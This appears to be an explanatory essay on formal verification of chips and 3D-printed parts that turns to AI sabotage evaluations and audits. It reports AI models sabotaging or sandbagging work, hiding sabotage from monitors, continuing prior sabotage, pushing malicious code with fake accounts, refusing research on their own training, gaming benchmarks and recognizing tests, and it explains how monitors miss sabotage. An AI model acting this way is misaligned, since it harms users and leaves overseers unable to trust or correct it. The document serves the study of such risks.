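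Some trojans activate only after a sequence of events or when a counter reaches a certain number. One way to check for these is to make a copy of the circuit for each clock tick, connect the copies in a row, and give the solver the whole row. The check covers only as many ticks as there are copies. At 100 million ticks a second, a 32-bit counter takes about 43 seconds to run through all its values, while 100 copies cover one microsecond. Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2023) note in *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* that such bounded checks miss trojans with very long triggers.

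The alternative is to let the solver start the circuit in any state. It can then begin with the counter one tick short of the trigger and skip the 43 seconds. But it may also pick a state that the real circuit can never reach, and so raise a false alarm.

### Checking a circuit against a requirement

Property checking compares a circuit with a written requirement instead of a second circuit. A requirement for the charging controller might be that whenever the temperature reading is above the limit, the current is off at the next clock tick. The solver looks for a state and an input that break this rule. In the trojaned controller, it would find a case where the trigger has disabled the limit and the current stays on. If the solver finds no violation from any starting state, the rule always holds.

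Someone has to write these rules, but engineers may be able to reuse them. In *Translating Common Security Assertions Across Processor Designs* (2025), researchers translated security rules for one processor, the NS31A, to another, the Ibex. Every rule carried over, and the translated rules detected every trojan the researchers planted in five parts of the processor.

But the researchers checked the rules in a simulator, which reports a violation only if one happens during the run, so the result isn't a proof. There were also seven trojans and seven rules in the part that protects memory. If the researchers designed each trojan to break one of the rules, the perfect score is little evidence about trojans that break none.

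A trojan that leaks data may leave every required output correct. Information-flow checking therefore tests whether a secret can influence anything an outsider can see. Suppose the controller uses a secret key to recognize genuine batteries. An engineer joins two copies of the controller, gives them the same inputs but different keys, and has the solver search for a case where a particular output pin differs. If no such case exists, that pin's digital signal reveals nothing about the key.

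A cruder version of the check marks every wire that the secret feeds into. Suppose a circuit has one secret bit s and one public bit p. If the output is 1 only when both bits are 1, an outsider can set p to 1 and read s from the output. If the output always equals p, whatever the value of s, it leaks nothing. Marking the wires would flag both circuits if s feeds into both, but comparing two copies clears the harmless one.

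In either version, an engineer has to list the secrets and the outputs those secrets may affect. Duque Antón and colleagues say that earlier information-flow methods had to model particular payloads and could not detect leaks through a physical side channel.

### Comparing a circuit with itself

Duque Antón and colleagues propose a method that needs neither a golden reference nor a specification of what the circuit does. It also joins two copies of the suspect circuit and gives them the same inputs, but it allows the copies to have different histories. In one copy the trojan may already have been triggered, while in the other it is still dormant. Once the payload acts, the copies behave differently.

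This approach suits circuits whose answer to a request doesn't depend on earlier or later requests. The researchers call these non-interfering accelerators. An encryption circuit is a good example. The same message and key should always give the same result, so it is suspicious if earlier requests change that result.

The proof goes one clock tick at a time. Software lists the registers and outputs that the inputs can affect within one tick, and the solver tries to prove that they are equal in both copies. It then assumes they are equal and moves on to the registers and outputs they can affect in the next tick, until there are no new ones. When a proof fails, the counterexample shows which register or output differs. A last check lists any registers and outputs that the inputs never reach, since a trojan that only counts encryptions could be among them.

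The researchers tested this method on 28 trojaned encryption circuits from the Trust-Hub collection and detected every trojan. They found 23 at the first step, four at later steps and one in the last check. Each proof took between 1 and 3 seconds on a desktop computer. One trojan was triggered only by four particular messages in a particular order, which random testing would practically never produce.

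Some payloads leaked the key through the chip's power use, which circuit code doesn't describe. The method still caught them because they needed extra circuitry to create the leak. One trojan moved key bits through a register to draw more power, and that register held different values in the two copies.

There were few false alarms. The clean versions of the AES encryption circuits produced none, and the clean RSA circuits produced two. The researchers also tested a communication circuit with more complicated behaviour and found its trojan, along with three false alarms.

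These results are stronger than a high score from a trained detector, because the method doesn't learn from the Trust-Hub examples. A mathematical argument supports the claim that the method finds every trojan of the kind it targets in a suitable circuit, and the experiments mainly show that the proofs finish quickly. But the 28 circuits use only two encryption methods, so they don't show how quickly the proofs would finish on very different designs.

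The method can detect trojans that store information, such as the number of messages processed. Duque Antón and colleagues left out three Trust-Hub circuits whose trojans respond only to the current input, because both copies of the circuit would receive the trigger at the same moment and misbehave in the same way. They say other methods already detect such trojans effectively.

The charging controller would also be a poor fit. It may need to track how long it has been charging the battery, so two sound copies with different charging histories would often behave differently. The researchers leave processors, which have the same problem, to future work.

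### Large circuits

Each added one-bit register doubles the number of states a circuit can be in, so a solver may run out of time or memory before it finishes a proof. An unfinished proof isn't evidence that the circuit is sound.

How hard a circuit is to verify depends on its structure as well as its size. *SAT Can Ensure Polynomial Bounds for the Verification of Circuits* (2024) deals with circuits of limited cutwidth. Cutwidth is measured by placing all the gates in a line and counting the wires that cross each gap between neighbours. It is the largest of these counts, using the order of gates that makes that largest count as small as possible. If the cutwidth stays small, the work of verification grows only moderately with the size of the circuit.

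Two circuits that add 32-bit numbers have too many possible input pairs for testing to prove that they always give the same result. But addition proceeds digit by digit, and only a few wires carry information from one digit to the next. If ten wires cross each cut between digits, a solver has to consider about 2^10 combinations at each of 32 positions, or roughly 33,000 in total. In a multiplier, many more wires cross each cut, and the number grows with the length of the inputs. This is one reason arithmetic circuits like AlphaEvolve's can be difficult to verify.

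Computer scientists long used the exponential-time hypothesis to argue that the solver's basic problem has no fast general method. The hypothesis was that every method for solving 3-SAT, a standard form of the problem, with n variables needs time of at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's AI refuted this in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than the hypothesis allowed.

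No one has reported any effect on practical solvers. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Lance Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat CDCL.

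### Behaviour that the requirements leave open

If the controller's specification doesn't mention what happens when the temperature sensor comes loose, no proof will cover that case. Duque Antón and colleagues cite an earlier method that uses a solver to search for trojans in such unspecified behaviour, but a person still has to decide whether what it finds is harmful.

A written requirement can also be weaker than it looks. Suppose the temperature reading is an 8-bit number, so it can't exceed 255, and an engineer writes the rule "if the reading is above 300, the current is off". The reading is never above 300, so every controller satisfies the rule, including one with no temperature limit. Engineers can catch this by having the solver check that the rule's condition can be met.

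Mathematicians have the same difficulty with Lean, a program that checks proofs. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries less about bugs in Lean than about people translating a theorem into it incorrectly, so that Lean verifies a different theorem from the one they intended. The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis is a mild example. Szeider found the Lean statement correct, but it gives a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, but a reader who saw only the word "verified" would not know that the two bounds differ.

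This matters more as AI systems take over the proving. In 2022 Fortnow thought AI systems were a long way from being able to fill in the details of a research paper's proofs, but in the November post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow writes that AI models now find the proofs themselves. A company could therefore have an AI system write both a circuit and the proof that it meets its requirements. A separate program can check each step of the proof, so the company wouldn't have to rely on the AI system's honesty about it. The company would still have to trust the requirements, so people should write those themselves or at least review them closely, which takes much less reading than reviewing a whole circuit.

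### What circuit code leaves out

Circuit code describes ones and zeros, while a real chip has voltages, heat and delays. A proof about a battery controller can show that the current switches off when the temperature reading passes the limit. If the sensor reads 10 degrees too low, the proof still holds, but the battery overheats.

Duque Antón and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their method can detect a power leak only if the trojan affects some register or output in the RTL code. A factory could also create a leak by changing the transistors. A proof about the code would not cover that, so someone would have to inspect or measure the finished chip.

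### Faults in the tools

A solver is a complicated program and can contain bugs. A wrong counterexample does little harm, because the engineer can run the circuit on it and see that nothing goes wrong. A wrong report that no counterexample exists is more serious, because it looks exactly like a successful proof. A saboteur who altered the solver would aim for this result, much as fast16 falsified simulations.

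The remedy is to make the solver record each rule it derives from a contradiction. Each rule should follow from the original problem and the rules before it. A much simpler program can check this, and researchers can prove that program correct.

SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026), from a research group in Karlsruhe, announces a checker of this kind for solvers that run on many processors at once. Such solvers share the rules they learn, so one faulty rule could spread to all of them. The checker verifies the reasoning while the solvers are running, and the researchers describe it as the first formally verified implementation for this kind of solver. A second paper from the group deals with equivalence sweeping, which scales up equivalence checks by breaking one large proof into many small ones. Sweeping looks for matching wires inside the two circuits, proves that they match and merges them.

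Even a perfect checker verifies only the formula it is given. If the program that translates the Verilog into that formula leaves out the trojan, the proof is valid but applies to a different circuit from the one that will be built. A company can reduce this risk by using translators from two different suppliers.

### What can be proved about a shape

Mathematics can describe a mechanical part exactly, as a set of points in space, even though the part has no inputs and outputs. A CAD program that drills a cylindrical hole through a block describes every point inside the block but outside the cylinder. The mesh exported from that program describes every point its triangles enclose. If the two sets are the same, the export was correct.

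*Formalizing Linear Motion G-code for Invariant Checking and Differential Testing* refers to earlier work on "correct-by-construction" CAD compilers, meaning their design guarantees a faithful result. A mesh can match the flat faces of a CAD model exactly but can only approximate a round hole, so a proof about a bracket with such a hole would have to allow for a small difference between the mesh and the model. The guarantee doesn't help if the CAD model already contains a flaw, because the mesh will reproduce it.

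Researchers have also built tools that work in the other direction, recovering a CAD model from a mesh. *egg* (2020) lists Nandi and colleagues (2018) among the developers of such tools, which produce long, flat lists of shapes. It also describes Szalinski, a tool that finds the patterns in these lists. Szalinski uses rules that never change the solid, such as the rule that rotating a shape by zero degrees leaves it unchanged. If a chain of these rules leads from one CAD program to another, the two programs describe the same part.

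This resembles equivalence checking for circuits. However, a SAT solver that finishes gives a definite answer, while a failure to find a chain of rules doesn't show that two parts differ, because the rules may be incomplete.

Szalinski's shorter programs may also help a human reviewer. A plate with 40 holes in a regular grid becomes one instruction to repeat a hole, instead of 40 separate instructions. If somebody has moved one hole by half a millimetre, that hole no longer fits the pattern and could stand out.

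### Rebuilding the part from its toolpath

A toolpath is further from the original design than a mesh, but software can also turn it back into a solid. *Formalizing Linear Motion G-code* defines the meaning of each command mathematically. Each movement that lays down plastic adds a box as wide as the nozzle and as tall as a layer. With a 0.4 mm nozzle and 0.2 mm layers, a 10 mm line becomes a box of 10.4 × 0.4 × 0.2 mm. Together, the boxes represent the printed part.

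The researchers' tool, GlitchFinder, then fills the boxes with sample points, compares the points from two toolpaths and colours the places where they differ. They tested it on 58 real CAD models. It was especially good at finding features too small to slice properly. In one mechanical part, a slightly curved gap between thin walls came out as a rectangle, and GlitchFinder showed the problem before anyone printed the part. It also found new errors that mesh-repair programs had introduced.

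A printing company could use this to compare a suspect toolpath with one it sliced itself from a trusted model. Comparing solids instead of commands removes much of the difference between slicers. The company in the blind test on toolpath files had no trusted model to slice.

GlitchFinder's comparison is not a proof either. The boxes leave out the rounded ends of each line, and the comparison can miss flaws that are small compared with the distance between sample points. The tool also handles only straight movements and flat layers of equal height.

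The definition's most important omission for detecting sabotage is the amount of plastic. A box's size does not depend on how much plastic the command feeds, so an even reduction in plastic, which every method in the blind test missed, would leave the rebuilt shape unchanged. Temperature does not affect the boxes either, although a nozzle that is too cold can leave the layers poorly bonded.

### Whether anyone has altered a mesh

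SAMS, which Roscoe and colleagues developed to make 3D printing more secure, represents a triangle mesh as three linked graphs. The most detailed graph contains the corners and edges of the triangles. The next records which triangles are neighbours, and the coarsest groups neighbouring triangles into surfaces when the angle between them is small.

The paper's proofs concern the graphs. For example, it proves that every triangle in a properly closed mesh has exactly three neighbours. A mesh with a hidden cavity also satisfies this, because the cavity's wall is itself a closed surface.

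The experiments don't test for sabotage either. The researchers loaded 2,779 files from a design-sharing website into SAMS and compared its counts of corners, edges and triangles with those from two established programs. The counts matched, except that one program counts each edge twice by default. This shows that SAMS reads files correctly, but not that it can detect tampering, and moving a corner changes none of these counts.

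SAMS may still help with that. If someone shifts one corner of a flat face, the triangles around it tilt and no longer belong to the same surface. The corner then becomes a point where several small surfaces meet, which is unusual. Roscoe and colleagues say this can reveal the shift if the shift is large enough and the angle threshold is small enough. They are still working on automatic detection and report no detection or false-alarm rates. Decorative parts contain many small surfaces by design, so false alarms seem likely.

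Analyzing a mesh's shape alone cannot prove that nobody altered it. A designer might have intended an odd corner from the start, and the resulting file would be identical to one that a saboteur had changed. Proof requires a record from before the possible change, such as a signature or a trusted copy.

Requirements for the shape are more promising because they don't depend on the file's history. An engineer can require that the bracket have no enclosed cavities or no walls thinner than 4 mm, and software can check the mesh for both. Roscoe and colleagues mention an earlier tool that detects cavities automatically. Such a check would work equally well whether the mesh came from an intruder, a careless engineer or an AI designer, as long as the requirement covers the flaw.

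### From shape to strength

Even a complete proof about the bracket's shape can't show that the bracket will hold the pump. The arm has to withstand the 19.6 MPa from the hand calculation, and that depends on the plastic, which the geometry doesn't specify.

Engineers learn a material's strength by breaking samples, and the results vary. Suppose the strength is normally distributed with an average of 25 MPa and a standard deviation of 2 MPa. The stress in the arm is then 2.7 standard deviations below the average, and about one bracket in 290 would break. If the printer lays the strands in a less favourable direction and the average strength falls to 15 MPa, nearly all the brackets would break, even though every one has exactly the right shape. Fatigue life is even harder to predict because it depends on constants that engineers can only estimate from long tests.

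The material also affects which shapes are dangerous. Roscoe and colleagues note that PLA, a common printing plastic, tends to fracture at sharp corners, and they suggest using SAMS to find such corners before printing. SAMS can locate a corner exactly, but people learned that corners are risky in PLA by breaking parts.

For a part more complicated than a plain arm, engineers need a simulation to calculate the stress. They could in principle prove that the simulation solved its equations to within a known error, which would guard against a falsified result. But any proof that the bracket holds would still depend on conditions, such as the plastic withstanding 25 MPa everywhere and the load never exceeding 196 newtons. Checking those conditions requires testing the printed plastic and measuring the forces from the running pump.

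## Sabotage evaluations of AI systems and what they could learn

A company that uses an AI system to design its parts can test the system as well as the parts. A sabotage evaluation tests whether an AI system can or does secretly sabotage work, and whether anyone notices. Researchers test ability by telling the model to sabotage a task and seeing how far it gets. They also give it ordinary work with an opportunity for sabotage, to see whether it does so unprompted. Ability alone is not evidence of bad intent, since any competent engineer could also design a bracket to fail.

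### Anthropic's tests of October 2024

Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) describes four early tests, which the company tried on Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In one sabotage evaluation, people made fictional business decisions that depended on more information than they could read without a model's help. The researchers had told some versions of the model to steer people towards the wrong decision without arousing suspicion. People who worked with the most aggressive version chose correctly less often, but they also found it more suspicious. The subtler versions had no statistically significant effect. Many participants noticed the sabotage or found it when they checked the model's work, while others accepted the advice without question. The wrong decisions may therefore have come more from apathy or misplaced trust than from skilful manipulation.

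The second test was a game in which one model tried to slip bugs past another model that reviewed its code. To win, the attacker had to plant several serious bugs that survived for two simulated weeks without prompting a closer look. It won about 10% of games against Claude 3 Opus and about 1% against the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those rates, an attacker playing ten independent games would have about a 65% chance of winning at least once against Opus and a 10% chance against Sonnet. The rules favoured the attacker, so Anthropic did not take either rate as a strong sign of danger.

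Another test concerned sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. A sandbagging model that could design a strong bracket might produce a mediocre one. The researchers trained a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and its performance on those tests fell to 36.1% of normal. Safety training then brought it back to 95.6%. This is encouraging, but a habit that researchers instilled may be easier to remove than one that arose by itself.

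In the last test, the researchers asked a model to grade conversations for harmfulness and secretly told it to rate them all as harmless. Another model monitored it for suspicious behavior. The grader lowered the scores, but the monitoring model also judged its behavior more suspicious.

These models are two years old, so their results are weak evidence about current models. The method is more useful today than the results, because most of the tests measured both how much damage the sabotage did and how much suspicion it caused.

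### Noticing sabotage in machine-learning work

In *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT Sabotage Evaluations for Automated AI R&D*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, researchers had AI agents sabotage machine-learning engineering tasks or sandbag on them while other language models monitored the agents. The monitors were good at noticing sabotaged code but worse at noticing sandbagging, which may produce a mediocre result without any single step that looks wrong. Combining the judgements of several monitors worked well, though the researchers doubt that monitoring is reliable enough where the stakes are high.

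Auditors who arrive after the work is finished have a harder job. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) describes a benchmark for this, Auditing Sabotage Bench, built by the AI safety organization Redwood Research. For each of nine existing machine-learning projects, the researchers prepared an honest version of the code, which reproduces a main finding of the project's paper, and one or two sabotaged versions, which change that finding. One sabotaged version made a real effect disappear by using too little training data, among other changes.

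An auditor received the paper and one version of the code, which had a 50% chance of containing sabotage. The auditor then estimated the probability of sabotage and proposed five fixes in order of preference. The table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the three language models tested, with people who had AI help.

| Auditor | AUROC | First fix was right | One of five fixes was right |
|---|---|---|---|
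| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 42% | 53% |
| People with AI help | 0.68 | 38% | 54% |

AUROC is the chance that an auditor gives a randomly chosen sabotaged project a higher probability of sabotage than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect auditor scores 1. Suppose the auditor's suspicion follows a bell curve for honest projects and another of the same width for sabotaged ones. An auditor with an AUROC of 0.77 that wrongly flags 5% of honest projects would then catch only about 27% of the sabotaged ones.

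The auditors often found something suspicious but struggled to decide whether it was sabotage, because real research code contains many bugs and odd choices that nobody meant as harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors usually overestimated the probability of sabotage, with most of their estimates above 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to underestimate it by accepting odd choices as reasonable, and often gave an estimate below 50% even when one of its proposed fixes was right.

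Auditors' success depended heavily on the kind of flaw. When the sabotage was an error in the code's logic or mathematics, Gemini's five fixes almost always included the right one. A poor experimental choice was much harder to identify, since an honest researcher might have made the same choice. For four of the projects sabotaged this way, every auditor's success rate was below 20%, even with five fixes. The researchers think omissions are the hardest to detect, because the auditor has to notice that something important is missing. Reviewers of AI-written circuits have the same trouble noticing a missing protection when no specification mentions it.

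Newer models would probably score higher as auditors, but they would probably also be better saboteurs, and the benchmark gives no reason to expect auditing to improve more than sabotage. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the sabotage, auditors of similar ability failed to include the right fix among their five proposed fixes in at least 27% of cases.

### Finding the saboteur

An auditor can also examine the model instead of its work. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic in a blind game, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's internal work and prepared two benign versions for comparison. An automated auditor then ran about 2,100 simulated conversations with each model. Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to study the results and decide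 which models were saboteurs.

All five answers were correct. Guessing by coin toss would get all five right only one time in 32, so luck is an unlikely explanation. However, the saboteurs were fairly easy to detect because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing. Some even wrote about their hidden goal in their reasoning.

The automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recognized the sabotage in individual conversations, but this evidence got lost among thousands of other conversations. If 20 of 2,100 conversations score 9 for bad behaviour and the rest average 3, the overall average is 3.06, which nobody would notice. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

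The outcome also depended on which benign models the saboteurs were compared with. The two benign models behaved worse than the version of Claude that Anthropic was selling at the time. Treutlein and colleagues say that if the benign models had behaved as well as that version, the scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs.

### Whether models sabotage work unasked

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models sabotage research without being told to. In its scenarios, the model works as a research assistant inside an AI company. Some tasks would change how future models behave or limit their autonomy, so a model that wanted to protect its successors would have a reason to do that work badly.

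*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) applies the tests to four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, which covers the three Claude models in that group, reports no sabotage. Two of the Claude models often refused the work, citing concerns such as the direction of the research or their involvement in their own training. An open refusal is not sabotage, because the researcher knows the work remains undone, but it removes a chance to see what the model would have done with the task.

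In a later round with newer Claude models, UK AISI again found no unprompted sabotage, and two of the models almost never refused. All the models sometimes left tasks partly undone, which could be an ordinary failure. The institute added a test in which the model takes over work that has already begun to undermine the research. UK AISI reports that an early version of Claude Mythos actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6, and 0% for Opus 4.7. In most of those Mythos cases, the model's reasoning did not match what it told the user, which suggests that it was hiding the sabotage.

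That result is consistent with the zero. A model that never starts sabotage may still continue it, perhaps because language models tend to continue in the manner of the text before them. The 7% matters to a design company if one agent takes over a half-finished bracket design from another.

Google DeepMind runs similar tests on its own models. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) found misbehaviour in about 2–3% of simulated runs with Gemini models. Many of these cases occurred because the model played a role too enthusiastically or pursued its goal too hard. When the researchers made the scenarios more realistic and removed hints that encouraged misbehaviour, the sabotage rate fell close to zero. Tests that are unrealistic or hint at misbehaviour can therefore produce sabotage that a model would rarely commit in real work.

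Even if a model never sabotages anything during testing, it may still do so rarely. One round of the institute's tests had 270 scenarios, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026*. If a model behaves well in 270 independent runs, its true sabotage rate could still be as high as about 1.1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would sabotage about 110 of every 10,000 brackets it designed.

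### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness, where a model recognizes a test and changes its behaviour, could make all these rates misleading. Suppose a model sabotages 5% of real tasks but recognizes 90% of tests and never sabotages those. It would sabotage only 0.5% of test runs, and 270 runs would have a 26% chance of showing no sabotage.

UK AISI tried to make its sabotage tests harder to recognize by simulating a coding agent's work inside an AI company. To check the simulation, researchers ran it on anonymous summaries of tasks that the institute's staff had given to Anthropic's coding tool, then asked models to distinguish these runs from records of the real work. The models could not do so reliably, so the simulated surroundings were convincing. But they reliably distinguished the sabotage tests from ordinary work, and UK AISI concludes that the tasks themselves still make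 the tests recognizable.

This shows that models can make the distinction when asked, but not that they make it unprompted. They mentioned that they might be in a test much less often in the new simulation than in the tool it builds on. The sabotage tests were also about safety research, and most of the staff's everyday tasks presumably were not, so the models may have told the two apart partly by subject.

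In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its developer. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. More tests of the same kind can't settle this, because the two explanations predict different behaviour only outside a test.

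Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. A model that thinks it is in a game may play the villain because that role seems to fit the scenario, which could explain part of what Lindner and colleagues saw.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, which draws conclusions from such tests. METR (2026) warned that evaluation awareness might weaken the company's assessment of the model.

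Anthropic published a broader report in August, raising its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (aims or behaviour the developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this estimate on a chain of claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour would probably have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that appears only in some situations. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

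Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

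If a low rating depends mainly on the model's limited ability, it becomes less secure as models improve. The review was also narrow in scope, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's checks.

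### From research code to brackets

These evaluations use business advice, software and machine-learning research, and none involves a model producing a physical design. Their rates are therefore not estimates of how often a model would sabotage a bracket or a circuit, or of how often an engineer would notice.

The game at Anthropic suggests that good behaviour on some tasks may not carry over to others. The saboteurs had learned from the company's internal work. They also sabotaged other Anthropic tasks and, to a lesser extent, coding tasks in a similar format, but mostly behaved normally elsewhere. Similarly, a model that sabotaged only CAD work could presumably pass a coding test.

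Auditors of research code can rerun the experiment, as many did in the Redwood test. With a physical design such as a bracket, they can rerun the simulation, but they need a long fatigue test to find out whether the printed part will last ten years.

### What tests of chips and printed parts could add

Anthropic compared its 2024 evaluations with inspections of nuclear power stations and flight tests of new aircraft. We infer the closer comparison, with chips and printed parts, from the cases, except where a named source draws the same lesson.

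People who evaluate AI systems already use blind tests like the one in the toolpath study. Treutlein and colleagues used one in their game, and *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes another. The researchers planted flaws in models that predict whether a patient will die or become dependent on care, and sealed the answer key. An AI auditor then had to find the flaws by questioning the models. The contest for the circuit-searching tool FANCI went further by recruiting outside red teams. By contrast, the people who trained the saboteurs and the person who looked for them at Anthropic were colleagues, so they may have had similar ideas about what sabotage looks like.

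False alarms get less attention. Puschner and colleagues reported 517 false alarms alongside 37 correct finds in their chip inspection, so a reader can work out how much checking each find required. Auditing Sabotage Bench includes honest projects, and its AUROC reflects both false alarms and missed sabotage, but a company would still have to choose a threshold before it knew the rate of either. Treutlein and colleagues also tested for false alarms by including two benign models. Neither was falsely accused, but with so few models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence.

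The base rates are further from reality. Just over 1% of the files in the toolpath test were bad, compared with half of the projects in the Redwood test and three of the five models at Anthropic. The auditor that catches 27% of sabotaged projects also wrongly flags 5% of unsabotaged ones. About 85% of its flags are correct when half of all projects are sabotaged, but only about 0.5% are correct when one project in 1,000 is.

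The evaluations use high base rates because low ones would require too much auditing. If one project in 1,000 were sabotaged, researchers would need 40,000 projects to include 40 sabotaged ones, and each project takes a person two hours to audit. They can instead measure the rates of missed sabotage and false alarms on a balanced set, then calculate the expected results at a lower base rate. This calculation doesn't account for boredom, because people who expect sabotage in every second project will probably look harder than people who haven't seen any for a year.

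Test sets also become less reliable with use. Detectors that did well on the Trust-Hub collection often failed on new hardware trojans. Auditing Sabotage Bench, which is much smaller with nine projects, acknowledges that an auditor could easily be tuned too closely to it. AI models, unlike circuit detectors, can also look up the answers. The US standards agency NIST reports that the company Scale AI caught models searching online for solutions to the benchmarks they were taking. When the company blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. NIST concludes that such a test may no longer measure what its makers think it does. The institute's later tests use a procedure for generating new scenarios, which should make old ones easier to replace.

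A chip inspector has a clear reference, the chip's layout. Some AI evaluations have an equally clear one. In the Redwood test, auditors looking for flaws in the code could assume that the published paper's methods were sound. The auditor of the clinical models could use medical knowledge, because a model in which old age protects patients from dying is plainly wrong. The reference is vaguer when one language model judges whether another's behaviour looks like sabotage. At Anthropic, such a grader found subtle flaws that might indicate sabotage even in the benign models. The rate of these flaws was useful only as a baseline for the saboteurs, and a baseline can also mislead, as the comparison with the version on sale showed.

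Shared faults may be the most neglected of these problems. Fast16 gave engineers the same wrong answer on every infected computer, and the checks in several AI evaluations could fail together in a similar way. The people in the Redwood test received an audit by GPT-5.2 before they began and relied heavily on language models to understand the code, so they were only partly independent of the models. At Anthropic, researchers made the saboteurs from the same model that graded the answers for sabotage. The institute's simulation builds on Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic made and uses in its own audits. If Petri rarely produces some kind of situation, both organizations could miss how a model behaves in it. Claude's review in the August risk report is hardly independent either.

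The test on clinical models shows that repeating an audit helps little when the auditor stays the same. In eight of those models, the researchers had reversed the effect of one patient characteristic, such as age. The AI auditor examined each model three times and found the same seven reversals each time. If it had a one-in-eight chance of missing any given reversal, independently in each run, it would miss that reversal all three times only about once in 500 cases. The missed reversal was the weakest, with an average effect that would turn a 10% risk into about 17%. A separate audit script found all eight.

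*CTRL-ALT-DECEIT* draws a related lesson from its own results, since combining several monitors improved detection.

### What only an AI system allows

Inspection doesn't destroy a model, as it does a chip under the microscope, and every copy of a model is identical, so an auditor can run thousands of conversations with it and return to any of them. Treutlein and colleagues took single steps from real work sessions and had each model redo them. This showed how the saboteurs and the benign models behaved in exactly the same situation, whereas investigators can't repeat a fatal climb with the same propeller.

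An auditor can also ask a model what it is doing, but the answers may not predict its behaviour. When the institute replayed the July incident, Mythos 5 often answered, when asked separately, that attacking the project would be harmful. It did not attack less when told that the target was a real, unrelated person.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and auditors can read it. Reading it exposed saboteur models at Anthropic and revealed the mismatch between reasoning and output in the institute's later tests. A propeller contains no such record of its designer's reasoning. Written reasoning is much weaker evidence when it looks innocent, because a model may leave out what matters. Treutlein and colleagues say that a model trained to hide its aims would be less likely to state them, and they leave such models to future work.

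A propeller behaves the same way on a test stand as in flight if the loads are the same, but an AI model that recognizes a test may behave differently. A hardware trojan can also stay hidden during tests, but its trigger is fixed, and for some circuits a solver can find it. An AI model could take almost anything as a sign that it is being tested, including a company name that sounds invented or a suspiciously convenient opportunity for sabotage. Researchers can remove the clues they know about, as the institute did with its simulated surroundings, but they can't list all the clues a model might use.
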